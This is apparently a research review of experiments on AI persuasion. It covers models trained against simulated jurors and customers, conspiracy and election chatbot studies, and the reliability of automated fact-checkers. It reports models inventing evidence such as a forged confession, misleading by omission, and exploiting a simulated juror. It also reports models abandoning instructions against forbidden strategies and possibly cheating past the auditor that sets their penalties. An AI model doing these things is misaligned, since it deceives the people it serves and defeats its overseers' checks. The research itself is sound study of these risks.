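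Whether models fabricate because they cannot tell evidence from invention does not change the share of claims that are false, but it matters for the remedy. Wei and colleagues added training on how to tell the two apart. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but still used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before, which suggests that they were not fabricating only because they could not tell the difference.

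#### Penalties and their limits

Instructions also lost their effect during training. Giving the 8B model a list of forbidden strategies cut their use by 13.8% at first, but the model soon returned to them when the reward depended only on the juror's belief. In some cases the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden but still used it in its argument.

Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that a judge model found in a game. After 200 steps, this reduced forbidden strategies per game by 56.7% for the 4B model and 55.3% for the 8B model. With clean demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%.

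Most of the improvement was in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe. Distortions, which include fabricated and misrepresented evidence, were harder to remove. One possible reason is that the penalty counts each strategy once per game, so inventing six facts is penalized no more than inventing one. The penalty also reduced how much training improved persuasion. The 4B model's belief shift improved by 27.3% without the demonstrations, compared with about 75% in the original training. The pattern was the same in larger versions of the experiment with Qwen3-14B and in tests that used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the juror.

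### Training on a seller's success

Abdulhai and colleagues measured how misleading a seller was by the effect on the buyer's beliefs. In their house-selling task, a language model estimated what the buyer believed about features of the house, such as whether it had a garage, before and after the conversation. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the distance between those beliefs and the truth, divided by the number of the seller's turns and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. More misleading sellers score higher. Unlike a fact-check, the measure can detect a seller who misleads by leaving things out.

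Models deceived listeners without being told to. Across four tasks and eight models, a judge model labelled about 26% of the speaker's turns deceptive, ranging from 12% in nutrition advice to 40% in a bargaining game. The effect of instruction tuning depended on the task. When selling a house, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.67 for belief misalignment, compared with 0.20 for the base version. In nutrition advice, where the truth usually serves the speaker's purpose, the instruction-tuned version scored 0.33 and the base version scored 0.52.

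One result seems to conflict with the Old Bailey findings. When Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the seller's success, its belief misalignment hardly changed, going from 0.42 to 0.44. But its success score fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the experiment cannot show how successful optimisation would have affected belief misalignment. Wei and colleagues' models, by contrast, became far more persuasive.

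Training against deception had a much clearer effect. Penalizing belief misalignment reduced it to 0.11, 77.6% below the standard instruction-trained model's 0.49. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in performance, although the success score was 0.40 compared with 0.53. Another version, fine-tuned on a filtered set of dialogues, had a success score of 0.52 and about half the instruction-trained model's belief misalignment (0.25), so at least in this task, a seller could become much less misleading and remain about as successful.

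### Small models, explicit scores and real training

All four sets of training experiments relied mainly on small open models, with 4 billion to 27 billion weights. Researchers can download and modify these models, which is rarely possible with the largest commercial systems. El and Zou fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, but the service rejected their election data as unsafe. A campaign's training data might be rejected too, though the campaign could use an open model instead. Small models also contain less factual information than large ones, so they may run out of true claims sooner and be worse at detecting claims they have made up.

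Each experiment also had an explicit score, much like a company's sales figures or user ratings. The score arrived within a few turns, so it did not reflect anything a user would discover later, such as that the assistant had never booked their flight.

These experiments actually trained models, although the audiences were simulated. El and Zou instructed their models to stay faithful to the source, and Wei and colleagues instructed theirs to be honest, so the increases in unsupported claims cannot have come from instructions to mislead. However, the largest increases in fabrication came from training that rewarded almost nothing but the audience's reaction, while commercial developers usually combine several goals in training.

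## Whether simulated users and automated judges can stand in for people

In the training experiments, a language model acted as the audience and decided which messages succeeded, and a language model also counted the harms. If the simulated audience is unrealistic, the trained model can learn habits that no real audience would have rewarded. An unreliable judge will miscount the harms even when the audience is realistic.

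### How well models predict people

In support of simulated audiences, El and Zou cite a 2024 manuscript by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models*. In it, GPT-4 forecast 476 effects from 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants in total. Its forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for a held-out set of experiments.

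This result shows that a 2024 model could often predict which treatments would move the average respondent most. El and Zou instead needed to predict which of two pitches for the same watch case would persuade a particular customer. A model can predict averages over thousands of people well and still be poor at ranking two similar messages for one of them.

El and Zou also cite several warnings about using language models in place of people, including *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* by Yuan Gao and colleagues (2025). They summarise the concerns by saying that the models may misrepresent how people behave, overfit to artificial dynamics and amplify biases from training. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* cites a more specific problem, reported by Ryan Liu and colleagues in 2025, that language models assume people are more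 rational than they are.

The choice of model also greatly affects the results. In the cognitive-models paper, Princeton researchers gave six language models the evidence from Old Bailey trials in three instalments, in a fixed order and without a prosecutor's arguments. They told the models to apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, and showed them the most incriminating third of the evidence first. After that first instalment, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 55.5% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 84.9%. When the instructions instead described a juror who is reluctant to abandon a starting belief, DeepSeek's rate fell to 21.8% and Llama's rose to 96.4%. Human jurors may differ from one another as much as these models do, but a researcher who simulates the whole audience with one model leaves out that variation.

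El and Zou described each simulated person with a short biography. The Princeton researchers instead used equations from economics and psychology, including one by the economist David Grether:

odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds of guilt before it)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if he were innocent. Suppose a juror starts with a 10% belief in guilt, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence of strength 9. If α and β are both 1, the equation is Bayes' rule and she ends at 50%. A juror who overreacts to evidence (β = 2) ends at 90%, and one who underreacts (β = 0.5) ends at 25%. A juror who gives too little weight to her starting belief (α = 0.5) ends at 75%.

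The researchers estimated α and β for real Old Bailey judges from records of 56,623 cases and wrote the estimates into the prompts. With stronger models, this improved the match with real verdicts by roughly 4.7–9.1% compared with describing a persona. This method had some advantage, since the estimates came from the judges' own verdicts. A better match also does not show that the simulated judges would respond to a persuader as the real ones did.

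### Exploiting a simulator

A simulator that predicts people well can still be a bad training target. If its forecasts have a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, about 28% of the variation in those forecasts is unrelated to the effects. These errors matter little for finding which of several existing messages work best on average. But training rewards whatever scores highest, so it favours replies that the simulator overrates. It can also produce replies unlike any that researchers used to measure the correlation.

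Economic theory gives another reason for caution. Listeners who revise their beliefs differently generally call for different persuasion strategies, as the cognitive-models paper explains, so a strategy that suits a simulated listener may suit real people badly. Consistent with this theory, training against a mixture of simulated jurors produced 2.5–12% more belief change, even when the new listener was GPT-5-mini. Since that listener is also a language model, the test did not show whether the advantage would hold with people.

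El and Zou's results were sensitive to how the simulated audience was described. When a second audience had demographic profiles instead of biographies, rejection fine-tuning no longer raised Qwen's rate of unsupported figures. The effect changed from a 139.2% increase to an 11.9% decrease on social media, and from a 22.3% increase to a 12.0% decrease in the elections task. Part of the reversal reflects noise in the starting rates, and Qwen's increase on social media with text feedback did not reverse. But if the direction of an effect can depend on whether simulated voters have biographies or demographic profiles, the effect on real voters is hard to predict.

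El and Zou's prompts also gave the audience very little information. Simulated customers read a description of their own character and the two pitches, but not the product description. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", and the customers had no way to notice that the product description never mentioned silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the harm. The simulation is probably less realistic for shopping, where the product details are usually on the same page, than for social media, where many people see a post without opening the article.

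#### A juror that reports a number

In the Old Bailey experiment from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, the prosecutor may have exploited the simulated juror. The juror had to state its belief in guilt as a single decimal number, which determined nearly all of the prosecutor's reward. During training, the prosecutor increasingly used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". It once said that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt "to over 90%", and another time that the probability was "98% or higher".

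A language model asked for a probability may tend to repeat one it has just read, whereas a human juror might ignore the number or resent being told what to answer. If so, training taught the prosecutor a tactic for persuading language models that would fail in a courtroom. Human jurors might also defer to a confident prosecutor, so this is only a hypothesis. Removing the numbers from the trained prosecutor's arguments and asking the same juror again would show how much the numbers affected the juror's answer.

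The invented confession in the theft case would probably work on anyone who trusted the prosecutor as completely as the juror was instructed to. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and explained that it had seen neither an eyewitness account of the theft nor a confession. In the next round, the prosecutor presented a handwritten note in which the defendant admitted taking the clothes. Real people also reveal what would convince them, and a dishonest speaker can supply it. But the same argument cited surveillance video, which a person who knew the date of the trial would likely reject.

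Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror, so their results probably do not depend on the quirks of one model. But the second juror was also instructed to treat the prosecutor's evidence as true, and it may share tendencies with other language models.

The British experiments allow a rough comparison between people and Wei and colleagues' simulated juror. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it persuaded participants no better than it did with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims had no positive association with persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. With the simulated juror, false information had one of the strongest positive associations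 with persuasion of any strategy.

An increase of 2.5 points is a weak test of fabrication. The British participants were also discussing policy rather than the facts of a criminal case, and nobody had told them that everything the model said was true. Still, the contrast suggests that the simulated juror rewarded fabrication more than people would.

Hackenburg and colleagues' stand-in for people, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations with real participants, did better. In tests on new participants, choosing the reply it scored highest made open models with only basic chat training 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. Gains from optimising against this stand-in therefore carried over to people. But choosing among 12 replies is mild optimisation compared with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and stronger optimisation might exploit more of the reward model's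 errors.

Simulation also resembles how some real products are developed. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* notes that developers already use simulated people in training and safety tests. If a company trains a sales assistant against simulated customers, the quirks of those customers affect the real product. The assistant may then make false claims that real customers would not have rewarded, and keep making them until someone tests it on people.

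### What 20 labels can establish

To check GPT-4o's judgements, El and Zou labelled 20 texts by hand for each of the five harms. They report F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and missed cases, of about 0.9 for four harms and 0.75 for unsafe encouragement. But half the texts in the check contained the harm, whereas GPT-4o flagged only about 2–5% of Qwen's social media posts for unsupported figures.

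The meaning of El and Zou's labels depends on how they chose the texts, and their description seems to conflict with their results. The description suggests that they took 10 texts that GPT-4o had flagged and 10 that it had not, and then labelled them. But their results table lists exactly 10 positives by the human labels for every harm. For misrepresentation in sales, it lists eight cases that GPT-4o caught, two that it missed and no false alarms. If they had chosen texts by GPT-4o's verdict, it should have flagged 10, not eight. Either they chose texts by the human label, or the table swaps false alarms and missed cases.

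Both readings give the same numbers only for unsupported figures on social media, with nine of 10 correct in each group. If El and Zou chose the posts by GPT-4o's verdict, nine of the 10 flagged posts were flagged correctly. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct flags runs from about 55% to 100%.

The missed case matters more because most posts are unflagged. The table below applies the check's rates to Qwen's posts before training and after text feedback.

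| Per 1,000 posts | Before training | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-4o | 17 | 48 |
| Correctly flagged (9 in 10) | 15 | 43 |
| Missed (1 in 10 unflagged posts) | 98 | 95 |
| Total with unsupported figures | 113 | 138 |

If the missed case was typical, GPT-4o missed about twice as many posts after training as it flagged. The absolute increase would still be about 25 posts per 1,000, not far below the 31 that El and Zou measured, but the relative increase would fall from 189% to 22% because the starting rate would be much higher. However, one miss in 10 is very weak evidence about the true rate. Its confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%, or from two to more than 400 missed posts per 1,000.

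Suppose El and Zou chose the posts by the human label. GPT-4o then wrongly flagged one of 10 clean posts. That rate can't be typical, because GPT-4o would have flagged about 100 of every 1,000 posts even if all were clean, and it flagged only 17 per 1,000 before training. The true false-alarm rate must have been below 2%, but the check can't rule out that all 17 flags were false alarms.

A more informative check would not be expensive, since a labeller only has to compare the figures in a post with those in a short article. If labellers found no missed cases in 300 randomly chosen unflagged posts, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of unflagged posts were missed cases. They would need separate samples from before and after training, and should not know which was which.

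### Checking the fact-checker

The automated fact-checker in the British study judged open-ended political claims using web search, which is harder than comparing a message with its source, as GPT-4o did. Hackenburg and colleagues also validated their fact-checker more thoroughly. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the models' messages, and the average of their accuracy scores correlated with the automated scores at 0.84 (confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88). The correlation for the number of checkable claims in a message was 0.87.

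This is good evidence that the fact-checker can tell accurate messages from inaccurate ones, but the correlation would probably be lower in ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues chose messages spread evenly across the 0-to-100 accuracy scale. Most of the models' claims were accurate, so scores in an ordinary sample would bunch near the top, where differences in accuracy are harder to detect. If the scores varied half as much and the fact-checker's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would drop from 0.84 to about 0.61.

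A correlation also cannot reveal a constant bias. A fact-checker that scored every message 10 points too low could still correlate perfectly with the professionals. Such a bias would affect the reported accuracy of 62% under the facts-and-evidence instruction and 78% under others, but it might barely change the gap between them. The comparison is also limited because all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the 62% and 78% figures came from the March 2025 version.

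### Could judging errors create the trade-off?

If a judge's error rates stay constant, they can hide a content effect or make it look smaller, but they cannot create one. Let *p* be the share of messages that contain a false claim, *s* the share of those the judge flags, and *f* the share of clean messages it flags by mistake. The judge flags a share *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all messages. If optimisation changes *p* but not *s* or *f*, the flagged share changes by (*s* − *f*) times the change in *p*. With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.02, a true increase of 5 points appears as 3.9. The direction of the change is right as long as the judge flags false messages more often than clean ones.

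The judge's errors can create a trade-off only if they change with optimisation. In El and Zou's social media task, this could happen if training led a model to quote more figures. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly objecting to any correct figure. It would flag 2% of accurate posts with one figure but 5.9% of accurate posts with three, a larger increase than El and Zou measured for Qwen. Hackenburg and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the share of claims that are accurate, which does not fall just because a model makes more claims.

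The measured drop in accuracy could also arise if the fact-checker wrongly rejects more true claims under the facts-and-evidence instruction. A model that has to produce many facts may turn to obscure ones, and a web search may fail to confirm an obscure claim that is true. If 85% of the March 2025 model's claims were true under every instruction, and the fact-checker caught every false one, it would have to reject 27% of true claims under the facts-and-evidence instruction and 8% under the others to produce the measured accuracy rates of 62% and 78%. A difference that large seems unlikely given the fact-checker's agreement with professionals. Having professionals recheck a few hundred rejected claims from both groups would show whether it exists.

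The judge's errors can also make an optimised model look better than it is. If the judge and the persuader learned the same misconception, the judge will pass the false claim. This is a particular risk in the British experiments, where one version of GPT-4o checked claims made by other versions, although the web search should reduce that risk.

The risk is greater when a judge also supplies the reward. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as the juror and also audited the arguments for forbidden strategies. Its audits determined the penalties, so the prosecutor could improve its score either by arguing honestly or by cheating in ways the auditor missed. The reported reductions of more than 50% in forbidden strategies may partly reflect undetected cheating, because the same auditor measured them.

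Wei and colleagues had graduate students in natural language processing review the auditor's verdicts on all 11 forbidden strategies in 30 games. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81. But they saw the verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised agreement. The games came from untrained models and from models partway through training with penalties. None came from the models that fabricated most, which were trained only on the juror's belief.

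This weakness probably doesn't explain why fabrications rose from about one to more than six per game. The auditor, unlike the juror, had the full list of evidence. It was instructed to count only specific, checkable inventions, such as a named person or a document, and to leave out inferences and doubtful cases. Wei and colleagues adopted this procedure after finding that a model could not reliably spot fabrications when simply asked to. The finding that training increased fabrication is therefore better supported than the exact size of the reduction from penalties. Using another developer's model as the auditor would have made the estimate of that reduction more convincing.

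### What an accuracy score misses

Even a perfect judge of individual claims would miss some ways of misleading people. An accuracy score doesn't count omissions. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gets innocent people convicted without saying anything false, and a house seller can score 100% without mentioning a leaking roof. A true claim can also mislead through its framing. If a speaker correctly says that spending on a programme has doubled, listeners may not realise that it was tiny to begin with. El and Zou describe one trained model's reference to "high-quality materials" as a grey area of this kind, since it raises a customer's expectations without being clearly false.

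Most scores also give every false claim the same weight. The post that changed a death toll from 78 to 80 counts as much as one that invented a massacre. In the Old Bailey theft case, the forged confession and a made-up time of entry would each count as one fabrication, although the confession harms the defendant far more.

A percentage also doesn't show how many inaccurate claims each person receives. In the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. The inaccurate share is less than twice as high, but the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rises from about 0.9 to 6.6. The study's averages for individual models also leave out conversations with no checkable claims, so a conversation that misled someone through vague suggestion alone would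 not lower a model's score.

These omissions can bias a comparison in either direction. A model that moves from vague reassurance to detailed argument may make more errors but still leave its listener better informed. If developers penalise a model for false statements, it may switch to true but selective ones, which would improve its score without making it less misleading. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of belief misalignment could detect such a switch, but it relied on a language model's estimates of what the listener believed. Researchers could instead ask human participants factual questions before and after the conversation, including questions about things the model never mentioned.

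## Being told to persuade compared with being trained to persuade

In most experiments with human participants, researchers tell a model to persuade. Critics object that if the model then misleads people, the result shows only that it can mislead and that it follows instructions. It doesn't show what the model would tell someone who asked for advice if it hadn't been told to persuade.

How much the objection matters depends on what the experimenter told the model to do. If the experimenter allowed it to invent evidence, its false claims may be simple obedience. But if the experimenter told it to persuade with facts, false claims violate the instruction, so obedience alone can't explain them.

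In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, asked how people could detect models designed around an antidemocratic ideology and, separately, how to stop people from prompting existing models to act as persuasive agents. Most of the evidence from human participants concerns the danger from prompting.

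### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, three of which gave models explicit permission to lie. It is a revised version of the paper that discussed whether lies or truths would persuade better. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again.

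An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so a rise in belief was usually a move away from the truth. That makes this a direct test of the audience effect. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief change, arguing for | Belief change, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
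| Safeguards removed, may invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, may invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, must be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

A claim counted as false if a model with web search scored it below 40 out of 100. In the first two experiments, the effects of arguing for and against a participant's theory did not differ significantly in size. Large changes were more common toward the truth, however. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

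The fourth experiment used newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them. Of the claims Claude made, 40.7% were false, compared with 88.6% for Gemini. The comparison therefore gives no sign that more lying brings more persuasion, though the models differ in many other ways.

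Corrections worked well. After a conversation that promoted a theory, participants read a warning that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. These participants received a tailored correction within minutes, whereas someone misled by a campaign's chatbot would probably have to find the correction alone.

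Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When the model argued for the theory, the effect was much smaller. Claude and Grok each increased favourable posting by about 9 points, just short of statistical significance, and Gemini increased it by 4 points, well within the range of chance.

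When models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory changed people's posting intentions roughly three times as much as arguing for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about repeating something that may be false because doing so can damage their reputation. Nobody published a post, but if the difference holds for real posts, false beliefs that a chatbot creates would spread less readily than its corrections.

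### What an accuracy instruction changes

In the third experiment, the researchers stopped allowing the model to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of promoting a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the effect of arguing against one hardly changed.

Part of the fall came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory but did not. In those conversations, it often started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. The refusals alone would have reduced the effect to about 8 points, and weaker arguments explain the rest of the fall, so the two causes were about equally important.

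This result supports the critics. If changing the instructions removes most of the false claims, those claims were largely a response to the instructions. But the researchers changed two things at once: they removed a permission and added a duty. Most business prompts probably contain neither. An experiment that only told the model to promote the theory would show how often it lies when the prompt doesn't mention lying.

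The comparison also has statistical weaknesses. Costello and colleagues did not preregister the third experiment separately, and they call its results exploratory. Its participants averaged 48 years old, compared with 59 in the second experiment. However, this age difference would probably also have changed the effect of arguing against theories, which stayed about the same.

The model could still mislead people with accurate claims. Under the accuracy instruction, it made false claims at almost the same rate for either side, but it still raised belief in mostly false theories. In the second experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. Selective use of true facts probably explains this, so an accuracy instruction can nearly eliminate the gap in false claims between the two sides and still leave part of the effect on people's beliefs.

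### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) told models to be "fact-based". In the weeks before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants. The American conversations moved candidate preference by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the effects in Canada and Poland were two to three times as large.

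A fact-checking model from the company Perplexity scored each message for accuracy from 0 to 100. In the United States, messages for Trump scored 22.5 points lower than messages for Harris. In Canada, messages for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre scored about 2 points lower than those for the Liberal Mark Carney. In Poland, messages for Karol Nawrocki, the more right-wing candidate, scored about 6 points lower than those for Rafał Trzaskowski.

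The instructions for the two candidates differed only in the names, so an order to persuade cannot by itself explain the gap. In commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". Lin and colleagues also had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the American participants, and all 12 were less accurate when arguing for Trump.

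It is harder to tell how many false claims the gap represents, because the fact-checker also marked messages down for bias. It gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph praising Harris's transparency, calling it "subjective and heavily biased". Persuasive messages are one-sided by design, so this scoring can make them look inaccurate even when they contain few false statements.

Lin and colleagues checked the fact-checker in two ways. Its scores for 207 online articles correlated at 0.79 with those of professional fact-checkers. A politically balanced group of 801 people also reviewed 80 of its evaluations of chatbot statements and, on average, agreed with each one. Neither check fully rules out bias, since the professionals rated articles rather than chatbot messages, and the laypeople saw the model's verdict before giving their opinion.

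Accuracy improved by about 5.6 points per message during the American conversations. The team's statistical model implies that the gap between the candidates shrank from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the fourth. If the AI models had been running out of true claims, later messages should have been less accurate. Four messages may be too few to exhaust a model's supply of true claims, but any shortage did not get worse during these conversations.

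In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some models to persuade without facts or evidence, and those models persuaded less. In Canada, the standard prompt raised the share of participants who would vote for Poilievre by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the no-facts prompt.

The no-facts messages scored 4.7 points lower for accuracy in Canada and about the same in Poland. In the British experiments, by contrast, the prompt that stressed facts was more persuasive but made GPT-4o less accurate. The Canadian result may be partly because the fact-checker marked down subjective praise, and a model without facts can offer little else. Even so, a more persuasive instruction does not always lower accuracy scores.

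### The referees' objections

*Nature* published the referees' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* with the team's replies, sent by the corresponding author, David Rand. One referee called the carefully written prompts "somewhat contrived" compared with what political operatives might do. Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the paper, asked whether it was surprising that the models had been polite and factual, since the prompts had told them to be.

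In response, the team added a condition to the Polish experiment that replaced the detailed advice with a simple instruction to persuade the participant to prefer one candidate. The simple prompt was 1.8 points less persuasive than the detailed one. The difference was not statistically significant, although the confidence interval ran from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 2.7. The models used similar strategies under both prompts, except that the detailed prompt produced more storytelling. Accuracy was only 1.1 points lower under the simple prompt.

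The models used facts and evidence without being told to, which answers the objection that the findings depend on the wording of the prompts. But they were still told to persuade, so the Polish condition doesn't show what an assistant does without that instruction.

Another referee called the no-facts prompt "extremely lobotomizing" because it also told the model not to use rationality or critical thinking. The results give this criticism some support, since models under that prompt answered fewer likely objections and did less to encourage careful thought. The missing facts may therefore not be the only reason those models were less persuasive.

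A referee also asked for an experiment that deliberately added or removed misinformation. Rand left this for future work, but noted that more accurate conversations had been neither more nor less persuasive, and that the Trump model had been less accurate than the Harris model but no more persuasive. He acknowledged that the models' accuracy had not been randomised, so these comparisons cannot show whether accuracy affected persuasion.

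Rand also co-wrote the conspiracy study, which included an accuracy instruction that comes close to the experiment the referee wanted. In that study, honesty did make the AI less persuasive, but only when it argued for the conspiracy theory. A likely reason is that a presidential candidate has some true points in their favour, while a false theory has little good evidence behind it. If so, how much honesty reduces persuasion depends mainly on how well the facts support the position, and an average across topics will hide much of the variation.

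### Training a model on persuasive arguments

Few studies have trained a model to persuade and then tested it on people. In one, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) compared several stages of training. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified to refuse fewer requests, and fine-tuned it first on web pages that promoted conspiracy theories and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, training the model on pairs of arguments to favour the one that had changed readers' ratings more.

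The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these three stages, texts from GPT-4, or, as a control, bare statements such as "The penny should stay in circulation". Each participant read about 10 political issues and rated their agreement before and after each text.

| Condition | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Bare statement | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Conspiracy training | 0.103 |
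| Conspiracy training, then persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| All three stages | 0.185 |

The study used its own rating scale, so these figures are not comparable with those from the 100-point scales used elsewhere. Training on persuasive arguments increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone. Preference optimisation added only 0.03. With about 175 people in each group, the study cannot rule out a real gain from preference optimisation of up to roughly 0.24 standard deviations.

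Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study cannot show whether the more persuasive texts were also less true. No group read texts from a model trained only to persuade. The team included the conspiracy stage because the starting model still refused to make text more persuasive when asked, but a company training an ordinary assistant would not begin with that stage.

The researchers used a system prompt telling the model to be "helpful, truthful and honest" during conspiracy training, but one telling it to increase persuasiveness during the persuasion stage. If they used the same prompts to produce the texts for participants, some of the difference between the stages could come from the instructions rather than the training.

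Another reason for doubt is that the study was not preregistered and its analyses disagree about the fully trained model. The table shows almost equal averages for that model and the one before it, but an additional analysis put the fully trained model 0.121 lower for people with typical starting attitudes. Both analyses put the gain from fine-tuning on persuasive arguments at about 0.075. This is reasonable evidence that training can make a small model more persuasive to people, but it does not test the content effect.

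The closest evidence on the effect of training models to persuade comes from the British experiments, where selecting replies with a reward model made open models slightly more persuasive and slightly less accurate with real participants. The models were also instructed to persuade, so even this result does not isolate the effect of training.

### What prompting can show about each deployment

The objection is weakest when an operator instructs a chatbot to persuade. A party that tells a model to argue for its candidate is doing what Lin and colleagues did, and a campaign worker could write their simple Polish prompt in a minute. Such a chatbot could therefore realistically make inaccurate claims, even when the party tells it to use facts. The conspiracy experiments represent a more extreme operator, who allows the model to make things up. They show what some models will do for a dishonest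 operator, but they do not measure how common such operators are.

These experiments cannot be used to estimate how often a consumer assistant misleads people when it hasn't been told to persuade them. They can give some idea of what its users might reward. In the first two conspiracy experiments, participants rated the model that argued for their theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. A developer that trained on such ratings could end up rewarding the misleading model.

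This inference warrants caution for two reasons. First, participants had chosen theories they half believed, so they may have rated the model on whether it agreed with them, and might have liked an honest model just as much if it had agreed. Second, in Costello and colleagues' combined analysis of all four experiments, the models that argued against theories received the higher ratings. Their discussion repeats the earlier finding without explaining the difference.

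Content that competes for clicks or sales lies between these cases. A shop may start by prompting a model to write persuasive descriptions. A prompted experiment can measure how accurate those first drafts are, but not how accurate the remaining descriptions are after the shop has spent a year keeping the ones that sell best and discarding the rest. If false claims sell better than true ones, the experiment will overstate the accuracy of the descriptions that remain.

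Prompted experiments can therefore overstate or understate the problem for a trained assistant. They overstate it if the false claims come mainly from a permission to lie that no developer would give. They may understate it because an instruction to be accurate works well on a model that nobody is still training to persuade. In the Old Bailey experiments, guidance against misleading strategies lost its effect as training continued to reward the juror's belief. A company that relies on a line in the prompt to keep a sales assistant honest could find that the line stops working after months of optimisation for sales.

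Researchers could separate the effects of instruction and training by training one copy of a model to persuade, leaving another copy without that training, and testing both on people with and without telling the model to persuade. Adding the same accuracy instruction to half of the conversations in each group would show whether that instruction still improves accuracy after persuasion training.

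## Experiments on agreeable and engaging models

Developers design most consumer assistants for people to like and keep using, rather than to argue for a candidate or conspiracy theory. Critics fear that optimising a model for engagement makes it less accurate, because the model learns to write whatever users approve of and users approve of less accurate replies.

The main experiments trained models to sound warm, had them agree with users, or trained them on predictions of human ratings. Each of these could increase engagement, but none of the experiments optimised engagement itself. For example, a hospital might choose a warm style because its patients are frightened, without caring how often they return. Similarly, someone who rates one reply highly may never open the product again.

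### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a change of style affects accuracy. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm versions. The training did not reward the models for pleasing anyone or prolonging a conversation, so it is quite different from training for engagement.

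In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions for rewriting the training text required GPT-4o to preserve all factual details. They also required it to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance, so the rewritten text contained more than a friendly tone.

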